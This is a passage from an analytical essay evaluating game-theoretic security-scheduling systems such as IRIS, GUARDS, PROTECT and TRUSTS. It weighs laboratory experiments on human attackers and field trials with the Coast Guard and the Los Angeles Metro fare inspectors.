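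How much such an omission matters depends on how strongly the attacker feels about price. Suppose A and B in the two-target game are two flights. At c = 0.6 he is indifferent between them, so even a slightly cheaper ticket for A makes him choose it, just as a small error about his payoffs did. At c = 0.65, B is worth 0.75 more to him than A, so only a larger saving makes him switch to A. If B is the cheaper flight, the defender loses no more than she expected. Abdulmutallab's interviews do not establish whether he used price to choose between flights he liked equally or gave up one he preferred because another was cheaper. He had attended a conference in Houston in 2008, which might have given him a reason to prefer it.

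The accounts of his planning do not mention any attempt to find out where marshals flew. Awlaki told him not to fly directly from Yemen to Europe because that could attract suspicion, so he went through Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria. This suggests he was thinking about intelligence agencies and border officials and gave little thought to marshals, although the lack of any mention of them is weak evidence.

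It is also unclear how much a marshal on board would have helped. Abdulmutallab got ready in the toilet, returned to his seat, checked the on-screen map to make sure he was over the United States, and pushed the plunger of a syringe under his clothes. An officer a few rows away would have had almost no time to act. In IRIS, a marshal on a flight makes attacking it less rewarding. This assumption is plausible for a hijacking, but much less so for a bomb that one passenger can set off from his seat.

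### GUARDS and the attacker who gets around checks

The TSA wanted help with a different problem, choosing which security activities to carry out at airports. Besides screening passengers, its officers patrol perimeters, screen cargo and check employees, and an airport cannot do all of this all the time. *GUARDS* (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security), by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, describes a program meant to choose among these activities at more than 400 airports.

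The attacker in GUARDS watches security over time, then chooses an area of the airport and a way of attacking it. Listing every weapon and tactic for every airport was impractical, so the designers described each attack by the checks it avoids. A suitcase bomb might avoid a perimeter patrol, for example, and an attack from the perimeter avoids luggage screening. The attacker needs more time, money or skill for every check he avoids.

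In the designers' example, an attacker gains 5 by attacking an unprotected area and loses 1 if a check catches him. Preparing to get around one check reduces his payoff by 2. If officers always run the same check, he avoids it and gains 3. If they choose at random between two equally good checks, he prepares for the right one only half the time and gains nothing on average. The defender's average loss falls from 8 to 2.

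This attacker is more inventive than ARMOR's, who only chooses a road or terminal. But the model still relies on guesses about how hard each check is to get around, and it adds them up one check at a time. Someone with an employee's badge might get past several checks with little more effort than it takes to get past one.

The payoffs come from a TSA questionnaire. Staff at each airport answer questions about each area, such as how many people an attack there might kill and whether access is controlled, and a formula turns the answers into values for both sides. Pita and colleagues explain that they avoided asking for the values directly because security staff may rate a successful attack on any area as −10 for themselves and +10 for the attacker, which would not show which area the attacker would prefer.

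The TSA wanted guarantees, and a plan within a known distance of the best might not have been enough. GUARDS therefore uses a method that finds the exact optimum. The resulting plan is guaranteed to be optimal only for the payoffs used in the calculation, which are still uncertain.

For the published evaluation, the designers generated 20 random games with ten areas each and compared their plan with two others. One spread officers evenly, and the other ignored the attacker's ability to avoid particular checks. Only the designers' plan gave the defender a positive average result. All three plans faced an attacker who avoids such checks, so the evaluation measured how much the defender would lose by ignoring this kind of attacker if one exists. It did not test whether real attackers behave this way.

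An early version of the program was being tested at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in December 2009, according to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues in *Security Applications*. By 2011 the TSA was evaluating the program at an airport it did not name. Tambe and colleagues described the same stage in 2012 and said the program would be used nationally only if the trial succeeded.

### Screening passengers by risk

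The TSA screens about 800 million passengers a year and used to screen them all equally. Under a plan called DARMS (Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution), it would give each passenger a risk level, based on flight history, background checks and similar information, and each flight a value as a target. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) presents a model for this, the threat screening game, developed with the agency. The screener decides how often passengers in each category go through each combination of checks, such as a metal detector followed by an X-ray machine. Each machine can handle a limited number of people an hour.

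The attacker knows these probabilities. He chooses when to arrive, which flight to take and how to attack, for instance with a non-metallic explosive on his body. He cannot choose his risk level. The screener does not know the attacker's risk level and plans using a probability for each possible level.

If fⱼ is the share of a category's passengers who go through combination j, and Eⱼₘ is the chance that this combination detects attack method m, the chance of catching the attacker is

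xₘ = Σⱼ fⱼEⱼₘ.

Suppose half the passengers in a category go through checks that detect a certain type of bomb 80 percent of the time, and the other half go through checks that detect it 10 percent of the time. An attacker in that category who carries such a bomb then has a 45 percent chance of being caught. If the better checks really detect only 40 percent of these bombs, the chance is 25 percent.

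Brown and colleagues assume that whatever the screener loses, the attacker gains. This assumption makes the plan safer, though it may look crude as a claim about terrorists' motives. For each risk level, they plan for the flight, time and method that would be worst for the screener. An attacker who picks his flight by the fare, or who has never studied the checkpoint, can do no more damage than that. In this respect the plan resembles the maximin strategy in the two-target game, and it needs no separate estimate of what the attacker wants.

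The screening model needs correct detection rates, a complete list of attack methods and sound probabilities for the risk levels. Covert tests, in which undercover staff try to carry mock weapons through a checkpoint, are the obvious way to measure the detection rates. The probabilities are harder to estimate. The White House review found that U.S. intelligence agencies knew of Abdulmutallab but that he was not on the terrorist watchlist, so a risk level based on the list would have missed him.

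An organization can also choose whom to send. Awlaki hosted Abdulmutallab for three days and questioned him to judge his commitment and suitability. Nothing in the court record suggests that Awlaki considered how airport security would classify his recruit, but another planner could. That planner would then be choosing the attacker's risk level, so the screener should prepare for the worst level instead of averaging over all of them.

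Brown and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games and report no trial at an airport. In those games, screening by both risk level and flight worked better than screening by risk level alone or treating everyone the same, because the simpler plans left some valuable flights exposed.

### Refuted or untested

An adversary model is refuted when an attacker does something the model rules out, and untested when nobody has made an observation that could have shown it to be wrong. Either kind can produce a bad schedule, but only a refuted model gives the planner a reason to change a particular assumption.

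The choice of Flight 253 does not by itself refute IRIS. An efficient plan makes many flights about equally attractive to the attacker, so an attack on any of them fits the model. Only the air marshals, who knew the payoffs and the coverage that month, could have checked whether Flight 253 was one of them. Abdulmutallab's reasons for choosing the flight are the evidence against the model. If he told the FBI the truth, not every attacker ranks flights by the features the designers described, though one case cannot show how many attackers choose differently. IRIS's assumption about surveillance was probably also false in his case, but it has not been tested for attackers in general.

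GUARDS and the threat screening game are untested. Abdulmutallab boarded in Nigeria and changed planes in Amsterdam, so he never faced TSA officers at a U.S. airport before his attack. The attack therefore doesn't test either model, though hiding the bomb in his underwear suggests he was trying to get around checks, as both models assume.

The evidence against IRIS depended on luck. Prosecutors wrote that Abdulmutallab would have succeeded if his bomb had not had a technical problem. If it had worked, investigators might still have traced his ticket and route, but he could not have told them why he chose Detroit.

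## Coast Guard patrols and the laboratory experiments behind them

Interviews like Abdulmutallab's are too rare to build a model on. The researchers behind ARMOR and IRIS therefore paid volunteers to play the attacker, and the volunteers often did not choose as the software assumed. In April 2011 the U.S. Coast Guard began using PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. PROTECT was the first fielded security game to use quantal response (QR), a model in which the attacker makes mistakes.

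### Pirates and treasure

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, turned the dog-patrol problem at Los Angeles airport into a game about pirates guarding treasure. The game had eight doors, one for each terminal, and three pirates. A volunteer saw what each door was worth to both sides, opened one, and gained or lost points depending on whether a pirate was guarding it. The main group of volunteers were engineering students, who started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games.

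The researchers also varied what the volunteers knew about the pirates' habits. In some games they knew nothing, in others they had watched 5 or 20 earlier rounds, and in the rest they could read the exact coverage probability of every door. Only the last condition matches ARMOR's assumption about surveillance.

Pita and colleagues compared the strong Stackelberg plan, the kind that ARMOR computes, with a new method called COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption). COBRA allows the attacker to pick any door whose expected utility is close enough to the best, and prepares for whichever of those doors is worst for the defender. It also assumes that people who know little about a set of possibilities lean toward thinking them equally likely. If the defender uses assignment i with probability xᵢ, and there are n possible assignments, the attacker believes the probability is

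x′ᵢ = α(1/n) + (1 − α)xᵢ,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal probabilities.

In the two-target game from the first section, take α = 0.5. When the unit is at A on 60 percent of days, the attacker believes the figure is 55 percent. A then seems worth 2.5 to him and B only 1.75, so he attacks A and the defender loses 4. She has to raise the true figure to 70 percent before the two targets seem equally valuable to him. With α = 1 he believes 50 percent whatever she does and always attacks A, so she can keep the unit there every day.

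Assuming perfect rationality hurt the defender most in the first of the four payoff tables. The strong Stackelberg plan was supposed to earn the defender 0.39 on average, but it earned −2.19 when volunteers could read the exact coverage. A COBRA plan earned −0.33, close to its forecast of −0.30. Even the maximin plan did better there than the strong Stackelberg plan. Pita and colleagues concluded that COBRA could improve security at Los Angeles airport.

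Only 5 of the 40 volunteers opened the door predicted under the strong Stackelberg plan, the same share that random choice among eight doors would give, but this does not show that they chose at random. The plan leaves several doors almost equally good for the attacker, and Pita and colleagues deliberately designed three of the four tables so that the near-tied doors were bad for the defender. In those tables, tiny departures from the predicted choice left the defender with an average payoff between −1.30 and −1.96. Perfectly rational volunteers who broke ties differently would therefore have caused much of the same loss. The experiment is stronger evidence against the convention that a tied attacker favors the defender than against the idea that people look for good targets.

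Assuming a perfectly rational attacker did not always produce a worse plan. In the third table, where mistakes cost the defender less, the strong Stackelberg plan at first beat every other plan among volunteers who could read the coverage. COBRA overtook it, scoring −1.35 against −1.50, only after the researchers tried a different α on 40 new people. The fourth table was zero-sum, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, the strong Stackelberg plan is also a maximin plan, so an attacker's mistakes can only help the defender.

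The evidence for the pull toward equal probabilities is mixed. When volunteers knew nothing about the guards, the defender's average score rose with α, in one table from −1.46 to 0.7. But assuming equal probabilities is hardly a bias in that case, because the volunteers had no better guess. Surprisingly, an intermediate α worked best in three of the four tables even when volunteers could read the true probabilities and the theory seemed to call for α = 0. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to evaluate plans that spread guards over many doors. If so, α improved the plans for a different reason than the researchers had in mind when they included it.

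### Predicting mistakes or limiting their cost

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) kept the eight targets and three guards but recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Every player saw the exact coverage, so the game tested how people choose targets, not how well they observe the guards.

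Yang and colleagues tested two models of human choice, prospect theory and QR. In prospect theory, people exaggerate small probabilities and typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Plans computed against a QR attacker did significantly better than COBRA's. A variant that made the least guarded target extra attractive did even better in some games.

Pita, John and colleagues soon introduced an alternative to QR, called MATCH, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. MATCH limits the defender's losses from the attacker's mistakes without trying to predict those mistakes. If the attacker chooses a target other than his best one, the defender's resulting loss can be at most β times the attacker's. Setting β to 0 gives the same guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives the strong Stackelberg plan.

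With β = 1 in the two-target game, MATCH puts the unit at A about 68 percent of the time. The attacker's best choice is then B, and the defender loses 2.04 if he goes there. If he goes to A by mistake, his payoff falls by 1.18 and her loss grows by the same amount. Under the equilibrium plan, a mistake that leaves his payoff unchanged increases her loss by 2.2.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH and QR on 363 people, who played 8,823 games. The volunteers' choices differed significantly from QR's predictions in 83 of 100 new payoff tables. To see whether a badly chosen λ was to blame, the researchers re-estimated it for 15 tables on which MATCH had outperformed QR. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which implies almost random choice, to 1.39. QR's predictions still failed on all 15, though QR had already done badly on these tables.

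This makes λ hard to use as a description of the attacker, since it seems to depend heavily on the game he is playing. Better predictions did not reliably produce better plans either. QR's plan beat MATCH's on only three of the 17 tables where the volunteers' choices were compatible with QR.

In response, Nguyen and colleagues proposed subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), which assumes that people judge a target by a weighted sum of its coverage, reward and penalty instead of calculating expected utility. Their experiments had 547 participants and 11,102 games. With weights fitted earlier to data from 33 people, SUQR's predictions were compatible with participants' choices in 51 percent of 100 test payoff tables, compared with 8 percent for QR. The table below counts the payoff tables on which each plan gave the defender a significantly better result.

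| Plans compared | Attackers | First plan better | No clear difference | Second plan better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH and QR | Online workers, 8 targets | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR and improved MATCH | Online workers, 8 targets | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
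| SUQR with new weights and MATCH | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the improved version of MATCH measured the attacker's loss with SUQR's weights and used a β tuned on the same data, most of SUQR's lead disappeared. Data about how people weigh targets clearly helped the defender, but the experiments don't settle whether she should use them to predict the attacker's mistakes or to limit her losses from them. The results for 24 targets are a reason for caution about reusing such data, since SUQR did best there after Nguyen and colleagues had fitted new weights to the larger game.

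The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite unit of Israel's military intelligence. Against them, the SUQR plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan on all 22 payoff tables, and the difference was statistically significant on 19, even though SUQR's weights came from online workers. The researchers had picked tables on which the competing methods produced different plans, which made differences in performance easier to find. The result is still the broadest evidence that a defender does worse by assuming attackers are perfectly rational, even when the attackers are skilled.

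Nguyen and colleagues also fitted QR to both groups and got a λ of 0.77 for the online workers and 0.91 for the experts. At these values, if one of two targets is worth a point more than the other, a worker picks the better one 68 percent of the time and an expert 71 percent, so the experts were only slightly better at the game.

### Attackers who come back

A poacher or smuggler may strike many times and learn from each attempt. *A Game of Thrones*, by Kar, Fang and colleagues, studied this with a game in which volunteers placed snares in a park of 25 cells guarded by nine rangers. Each volunteer played five rounds over about two weeks. After every round, the researchers fitted the model being tested to the attacks so far and changed the patrols. They recruited a new group for each model, and an average of 38 people per group finished all five rounds.

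When Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to the first round, they got a positive weight on coverage, as if rangers attracted poachers. They proved that a defender who believed this should stop randomizing, which would leave the unguarded cells permanently safe for poachers. The volunteers actually avoided heavily guarded cells but treated low and moderate coverage much the same, a pattern that a linear weight could not represent.

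Their own model, SHARP, replaces the true coverage p with a perceived value:

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameters δ and γ set the height and shape of the curve. With the values Kar and colleagues fitted in one park, δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, a 25 percent chance of meeting a ranger feels like 17 percent and a 75 percent chance feels like 87 percent. Prospect theory predicts the reverse, that people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, so a security planner who used its standard curve would have corrected for the wrong error.

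SHARP also assumes that attackers learn from success. Of the volunteers who got away with an attack, 75 percent chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 percent of those who were caught. Learning probably explains some of this gap, but preferences may also contribute, because people who like lightly guarded cells get caught less often and would tend to go back to such cells anyway.

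Most of the models did badly in the early rounds. In the second round on one map, SUQR with the corrected probabilities earned the defender −5.26, while maximin earned −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. The defender had seen how people responded to only a few levels of coverage, and SUQR extrapolated from those to the rest. On another map, SUQR's total took five rounds to overtake maximin's. SHARP avoided the early losses by giving less weight to the data at first. An agency that faces poachers might make up the loss from a bad second round in later rounds, but one that expects a single terrorist attack could not.

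### PROTECT in Boston

The Coast Guard has too few boats to guard every terminal, bridge or ship in a port all the time. In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues model its patrols as a game in which an attacker watches them and then chooses one target. A contracted risk analysis firm valued the targets based on factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths.

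The designers first tried to plan a route from each target to the next, but this would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and looked like micromanagement of the crews. Instead, they grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. In each area the crew carries out a shorter or longer activity, and the longer ones are more likely to catch an attacker. PROTECT therefore calculates coverage by multiplying how often a crew visits an area by the share of attacks its activity would stop. If a crew visits on 60 percent of patrols and its activity would stop half of all attacks, the coverage is 30 percent. The designers based the share of attacks stopped on how long the activity lasts, without data on attackers it had stopped.

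The designers had no data on real attackers from which to estimate λ either. Coast Guard experts ruled out both an attacker who picks targets at random and one who never errs. These discussions led to a range from 0.5 to 4; with Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already concentrates on a single target. The designers tried values within the range and chose 1.5 because it gave the Coast Guard the best average result across the range. The value is therefore a compromise that suits the defender rather than an estimate from attackers' behavior. Shieh and colleagues call the choice of λ "a complex issue" and leave it for future work.

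An attacker with λ = 1.5 picks the better of two targets about 82 percent of the time when they differ by one point. If a point in the Boston model is worth roughly as much as a point in the laboratory game, this attacker is more careful than the Israeli experts who played it.

Because the Boston game was zero-sum, the switch to QR was less cautious than it looks. As in the fourth pirate table, the strong Stackelberg plan was already a maximin plan, so it guaranteed the Coast Guard a minimum payoff whatever mistakes the attacker made. A QR plan gives up part of that guarantee to gain from his mistakes. Suppose the attacker's payoffs in the two-target game were the exact opposite of the defender's. Under maximin she would still lose 2.31 wherever he went. The best plan against a QR attacker with λ = 1.5 raises the unit's share of time at A from 77 to 80 percent. She then loses 2.26 if he errs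 as expected, but 2.40 if he never errs.

Such a bet can succeed. Two of the 22 payoff tables that Nguyen and colleagues gave to the intelligence experts were generated to be zero-sum, and the SUQR plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan on those as well. But the reason for distrusting the strong Stackelberg plan in the pirate game was that small mistakes by the attacker could be disastrous for the defender, and that reason did not apply in Boston.

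Shieh and colleagues compared the two plans in simulations of the Boston port. The QR plan did better against attackers with any λ between 0.5 and 4. They then let the attacker misjudge each target's coverage by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, let the crews' actual coverage differ from the plan by the same amounts, and changed the attacker's payoffs at random. The QR plan still did better with each kind of error.

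When patrols departed from the schedule, the QR plan did better than the strong Stackelberg plan at every λ that the designers tried, from 0 to 6. The strong Stackelberg plan leaves several targets tied as the worst for the defender, so a random shortfall is likely to hit one of them, while the QR plan usually has only one worst target. This helps an agency whose crews may be called away from a patrol. The tests are weaker evidence for choosing between attacker models, because every simulated attacker followed QR and chose from the same list of targets.

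### What changed on the water

The Coast Guard also released more detailed data on actual patrols than the Los Angeles police or the air marshals had. Before PROTECT, crews patrolled much more on one day of the week than on any other, and very little on another. More valuable areas got more visits than less valuable ones on some days and fewer on others. After PROTECT, no day had so few patrols, and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits.

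These records show that the program changed how the crews patrolled and that the crews no longer left a weekly gap for an attacker to exploit, but not whether anyone had been watching. Shieh and colleagues add that there were no documented reports of illegal activity in the port before PROTECT, and that crews reported more of it afterward. The Coast Guard added no boats or crews, so a bigger budget cannot explain the increase, though it might at Los Angeles airport. But the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedules may explain only part of the increase. Smugglers and trespassers are also different from the attackers in the model.

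Some users doubted that the schedules were random. One noted that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. But if each of 60 patrols starts at one of 24 hours chosen at random, about two of the hours will on average never come up. Another user complained that boats kept returning to the same area, which was worth about ten times as much as the areas they rarely visited. The designers had to explain both points because a crew that distrusts a schedule may not follow it.

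The Coast Guard judged the Boston trial a success and was evaluating the program in New York, according to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013). Kraus (2016) reports in *Human-Agent Decision-making* that the program was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

### The mock attackers

The Coast Guard had also set up an Adversary Perspective Team, whose members assessed the port as terrorists might. For the PROTECT study, the adversary was anyone with ties to al-Qaeda or its affiliates. The team considered the known goals and abilities of such people, including their skills, resources, commitment and cultural background. It looked for possible attacks and judged how strongly the patrols would deter them, once before PROTECT and once after. It found that deterrence had improved, but Shieh and colleagues report this only as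 a "positive trend", without figures.

When the team assessed the patrols after PROTECT, it was partly assessing its own work. It had helped write the new guidance for boat crews, and its advice, together with that of Coast Guard headquarters, had led the designers to drop the assumption of perfect rationality.

A more basic problem is that the team started from the Coast Guard's assumptions about the enemy. It could work out what an al-Qaeda member would do if those assumptions were right, but it was poorly equipped to discover that the next attacker would be someone else. An airport team with similar instructions might never have thought of a gunman who targeted security officers, or a bomber who chose his flight by the fare. The team's members also risked nothing themselves, so they had to imagine how a patrol boat would affect someone willing to die. People may be bad at that however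 much they know about al-Qaeda.

Mock attackers provide much better evidence when they succeed than when they report being deterred. If a team finds a way to reach a target unseen, the gap in the patrols exists whatever real terrorists are like. But the value of a team's report that the patrols look discouraging depends on whether the team thinks as terrorists do.

Oil tankers are a good example of what such a team could look for. Shieh and colleagues mention documents found in Osama bin Laden's house in 2011, which showed that al-Qaeda operatives had studied tankers and concluded that it was best to blow them up from the inside because the hulls were so strong. A patrol boat might stop a small craft packed with explosives but would do little about a bomb already on board. PROTECT gives each patrol activity a chance of stopping an attack on a target but doesn't distinguish between methods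 of attack.

### From volunteers to terrorists

The volunteers saw a complete list of targets and their payoffs, and most of them also saw the exact coverage. They could not attack anything else or save money on a ticket. The experiments therefore took for granted the assumptions about payoffs and surveillance that had looked doubtful in the airport cases. They tested only how people choose when they have all the information the model assumes they have.

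Several of the online studies also dropped players who failed to pick an obviously best target in a practice game. This is a sensible way to remove people who click without reading, but it also removes anyone who ignores payoffs and coverage for other reasons, such as the attacker who goes to A from habit.

Players in the pirate and MATCH games earned only 15 cents a point, and those in the MATCH games owed nothing if their total fell below zero. Terrorists may have months to plan and an organization to correct their mistakes, which could make them more like the flawless attacker, but they may also be frightened, badly informed or in a hurry, which could make them less like it. The tests with intelligence experts are slight evidence that the results apply to terrorists, because skill made only a modest difference to the choices. But the experts were also shown the payoffs, and people who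 study terrorists may not choose as terrorists do.

The laboratory finding most likely to carry over to real attackers is that people do not reliably act on small differences in expected utility. Students, online workers and intelligence experts all behaved this way, and it would be surprising if terrorists did not. A plan that works only if the attacker notices such differences is therefore a bad plan. The particular values of λ and of the SUQR weights are much less likely to carry over, since they changed from one laboratory game to another. Researchers later tested SUQR on data from actual poaching rather than on the behavior of paid volunteers.

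Supporters of PROTECT can accept all of this, because QR can be an improvement without being true. Assuming that terrorists' λ lies between 0.5 and 4 is a far weaker claim than assuming that they never err. QR badly describes the attacker in the original two-target game who goes to A from habit, but the plan computed for λ = 1 still cuts the defender's loss to him from 4 to 2.8. The QR plan puts more protection where an unexpected attack would do the most harm, which helps even when the attack has a different cause from the one QR assumes.

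This is a good argument for preferring QR to the strong Stackelberg plan in games where the attacker's small mistakes can hurt the defender badly. It does not show that QR is better than MATCH or maximin, which also protect against mistakes and do not need a λ. The argument is weaker still in Boston, because QR replaced a maximin plan there. To prefer QR, the Coast Guard had to believe that terrorists make roughly the kind of mistakes QR describes, and the simulations could not test this because they assumed it.

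## Fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro

Few people attack airports or harbors, but thousands ride trains without a ticket every day. Fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro Rail system therefore gave the research group behind ARMOR and PROTECT a much better chance to test a security game. Officers could follow one kind of schedule on some days and another on the rest, then compare how many offenders they caught under each.

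The railway had no gates or turnstiles. The law required passengers to buy a ticket, and officers of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department checked some passengers' tickets on trains and in stations. About 300,000 people rode the trains each day. Consultants had estimated in 2007 that 6 percent of riders had no ticket and that evasion cost $5.6 million a year.

### Riders who compare a fine with a fare

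*TRUSTS* (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), by Yin, Jiang and colleagues, models the sheriff's department as the defender and every rider as a separate attacker. In the model, a rider makes the same trip at the same time each day, knows the exact chance of an inspection on it, and does not pay when the expected fine is below the $1.50 fare. The legal fine could be $200, but officers sometimes gave only a warning, so the model uses $100. A rider therefore evades the fare whenever the chance of an inspection is below 1.5 percent.

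If sₖ is the share of riders who make trip k and iₖ is the chance of an inspection on that trip, the department's expected revenue per rider is

Σₖ sₖ min(1.50, 100iₖ).

Raising iₖ above 1.5 percent brings in no more money, so the program uses the extra inspections on other trips. The department receives whatever riders pay, so the game is zero-sum and the strong Stackelberg plan is also a maximin plan, as it was in Boston.

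Yin and colleagues defend the assumption about surveillance by citing a survey in which more than 82 percent of riders used the system at least three days a week. But inspections are so rare that even a daily commuter would struggle to learn their probabilities. At 1.5 percent, a commuter who takes the same train each weekday meets an inspector on about one trip in 67, or once every three months. In a year of 250 such trips, he can expect two or three inspections if the true chance is 1 percent and five if it is 2 percent. Luck could easily hide that difference, yet in the model he evades the fare at 1 percent and pays it at 2 percent. Riders can pool what they see, and uniformed officers are easy to spot, so people may have a rough idea of where inspections are common, but they are much less likely to know the exact probabilities.

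The patrols are hard to plan because officers have to catch scheduled trains. TRUSTS treats the timetable as a network in which each point is a station at a particular time and each link is either a train ride or a wait in the station. A patrol is a path through this network. There are trillions of possible patrols, so the program first works out how often officers should use each link and then assembles patrols that match. Its most profitable four-hour schedules had officers switch between trains, or between a train and a station, 19 to 27 times on average. The designers could cut this to fewer than ten on every line by giving up 3 percent of the expected revenue. They had considered that officers might find a schedule too complicated to follow, but not what would happen if a simple schedule was interrupted.

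### Interrupted patrols

In the first test runs, in January 2012, one patrol unit spent about four hours on the Red Line on each of two days. The officers checked 851 tickets, cited 41 people and arrested three felons. They managed the four or five switches each schedule required. But they checked fewer than two passengers a minute, while the program had assumed ten.

An error of that size matters when the threshold is 1.5 percent. A rider with a predicted 2 percent chance of inspection would have an expected fine of $2, but at the officers' real pace it would have been roughly 36 cents. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) lowered the assumed inspection rate to three passengers a minute.

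They also report a more serious failure. Citations, felony arrests, emergencies or other events interrupted patrols in four of five trials by the sheriff's department. The patrols were meant to catch riders without tickets, but an officer who stopped to cite one could miss her next train. The rest of her schedule then listed trains and stations she could no longer reach in time, and officers often abandoned the whole schedule.

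The error was in what the defender did, so a better account of how riders choose would not have helped. Methods such as RECON, which allow for small departures from a plan, would not have helped much either, because they do not specify where an officer should go after missing her train.

Delle Fave and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a policy, which gives officers an instruction for any station and time. If officers plan to leave a station on the 9:10 train but spend 12 minutes writing a citation, the policy's entry for that station at 9:22 might send them to the next northbound train or keep them in the station to check tickets. The choice can be random, so passengers still cannot predict where officers will go. Officers carried a phone app loaded with schedules drawn from the policy. After a delay, they entered their location and the app showed a new schedule starting from there.

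The designers calculate the policy with a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when actions have uncertain results. Write w(s,a) for the probability that a patrol reaches state s, meaning a place and a time, and takes action a there. Write T(s,a,s′) for the probability that the action leads to state s′, which may be later than planned. If fₖ(s,a,s′) is the share of riders on trip k whom officers check along the way, the chance of an inspection on that trip is approximately

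iₖ = Σ fₖ(s,a,s′) w(s,a) T(s,a,s′),

where the sum runs over all states and actions and, if there are several patrol units, over all of them. The program then chooses w to maximize the revenue formula above. Delays now lower the inspection chances in the calculation as they do on the railway. The sum slightly overstates the chances because it can count the same evader twice, but in simulations the resulting policies always earned more than 99 percent of the upper limit on revenue.

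In simulations of the Red Line with six patrol units working for three hours, 11.2 percent of riders evaded fares under the original schedules when there were no delays. With a 5 percent chance of a ten-minute delay at each step, the rate rose to 74.3 percent if officers dropped an interrupted schedule, and to 43.9 percent if they carried on with random actions. Under the new policy, the rate barely rose with delays. When officers chose every action at random from the start, about 80 percent of riders evaded fares, with or without delays.

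Revenue fell much less than these rates suggest. At the same 5 percent chance of delay, officers who dropped interrupted schedules still brought in 73.5 percent as much as officers who followed the new policy. This is probably because an efficient plan keeps many riders close to the point where they would stop paying. In the original TRUSTS simulations of the Red Line, 45 to 50 percent of riders faced an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70. If missed inspections lower a rider's expected fine from $1.60 to $1.40, he stops buying the $1.50 ticket. The game is zero-sum, so the department loses only what he saves, an average of ten cents per trip. But with so many riders near that point, small errors can greatly change the number who ride without tickets, which matters to a department that also wants trains to look orderly.

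The simulated riders know exactly how often officers turn up, including the effect of delays, and none pays out of honesty or habit. Delle Fave and colleagues treated only 6 percent of real riders as potential evaders when they estimated the money at stake, about $2.4 million a year. The 74.3 percent is best read as a share of riders who behave like the simulated ones, not as a forecast for the whole railway.

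### Twenty-one days on the Blue Line

The sheriff's department then allowed a field comparison on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day the department picked two officers at random to patrol for up to two hours. The officers used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days, for 855 minutes, and random schedules on 10 days, for 765 minutes. Nobody told them which kind they had. The department advised against testing fixed schedules any further, so both kinds came from policies that could give new instructions after a delay.

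The designers did not know how long or how common delays would be, so they computed a policy for each of many versions of the problem with different delays. They chose the policy with the best worst-case revenue across all the versions. Officers asked for new instructions after a delay 34 times, on 18 of the 21 days, so a fixed schedule would have failed on most days. The average delay lasted 12 minutes. Delays came about once every 48 minutes under both kinds of schedule, so they do not explain the difference in results.

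Officers could also ask for a new schedule if they thought they would catch more evaders elsewhere. They did this eight times with the random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. Delle Fave and colleagues conclude that the game-theoretic schedules were being compared with random schedules improved by officers' knowledge. The improvement was probably modest, since officers made at most one such change per patrol, but their requests suggest that they found the random schedules worse.

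| Average per 30 minutes of patrol | Game-theoretic schedules | Random schedules that officers could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers with game-theoretic schedules made 63 percent more captures (warnings, citations and arrests combined) than officers with random schedules. They also checked 59 percent more passengers, and they caught almost the same share of the people they checked. The program sent officers to places with more riders, because it used ridership figures that the random schedules ignored, but it did not find trains where evasion was unusually common.

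The differences were statistically significant, but the test treated each half hour as a separate observation. Delle Fave and colleagues argue this is fair because officers met different passengers each time. But a quick or slow pair of officers would affect every half hour of a patrol, so the effective sample size is closer to the 21 patrols than to the about 50 half hours.

Even so, this trial produced better evidence than any earlier deployment. It compared two kinds of schedule on the same railway, with real offenders and officers who did not know which kind they were following. A department that wants to catch more people without tickets has good reason to prefer the game-theoretic schedules to random ones.

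The experiment provides much less evidence on whether riders behave as the model assumes. Delle Fave and colleagues point out that 21 short patrols gave riders no time to learn the strategy, so the experiment tested it only as a maximin strategy and did not test the surveillance assumption. If riders had learned the inspection chances and responded, officers should have caught a smaller share of passengers in the places officers visited most. A strategy that successfully deterred fare evasion would then have looked like a failure when judged by the number of captures.

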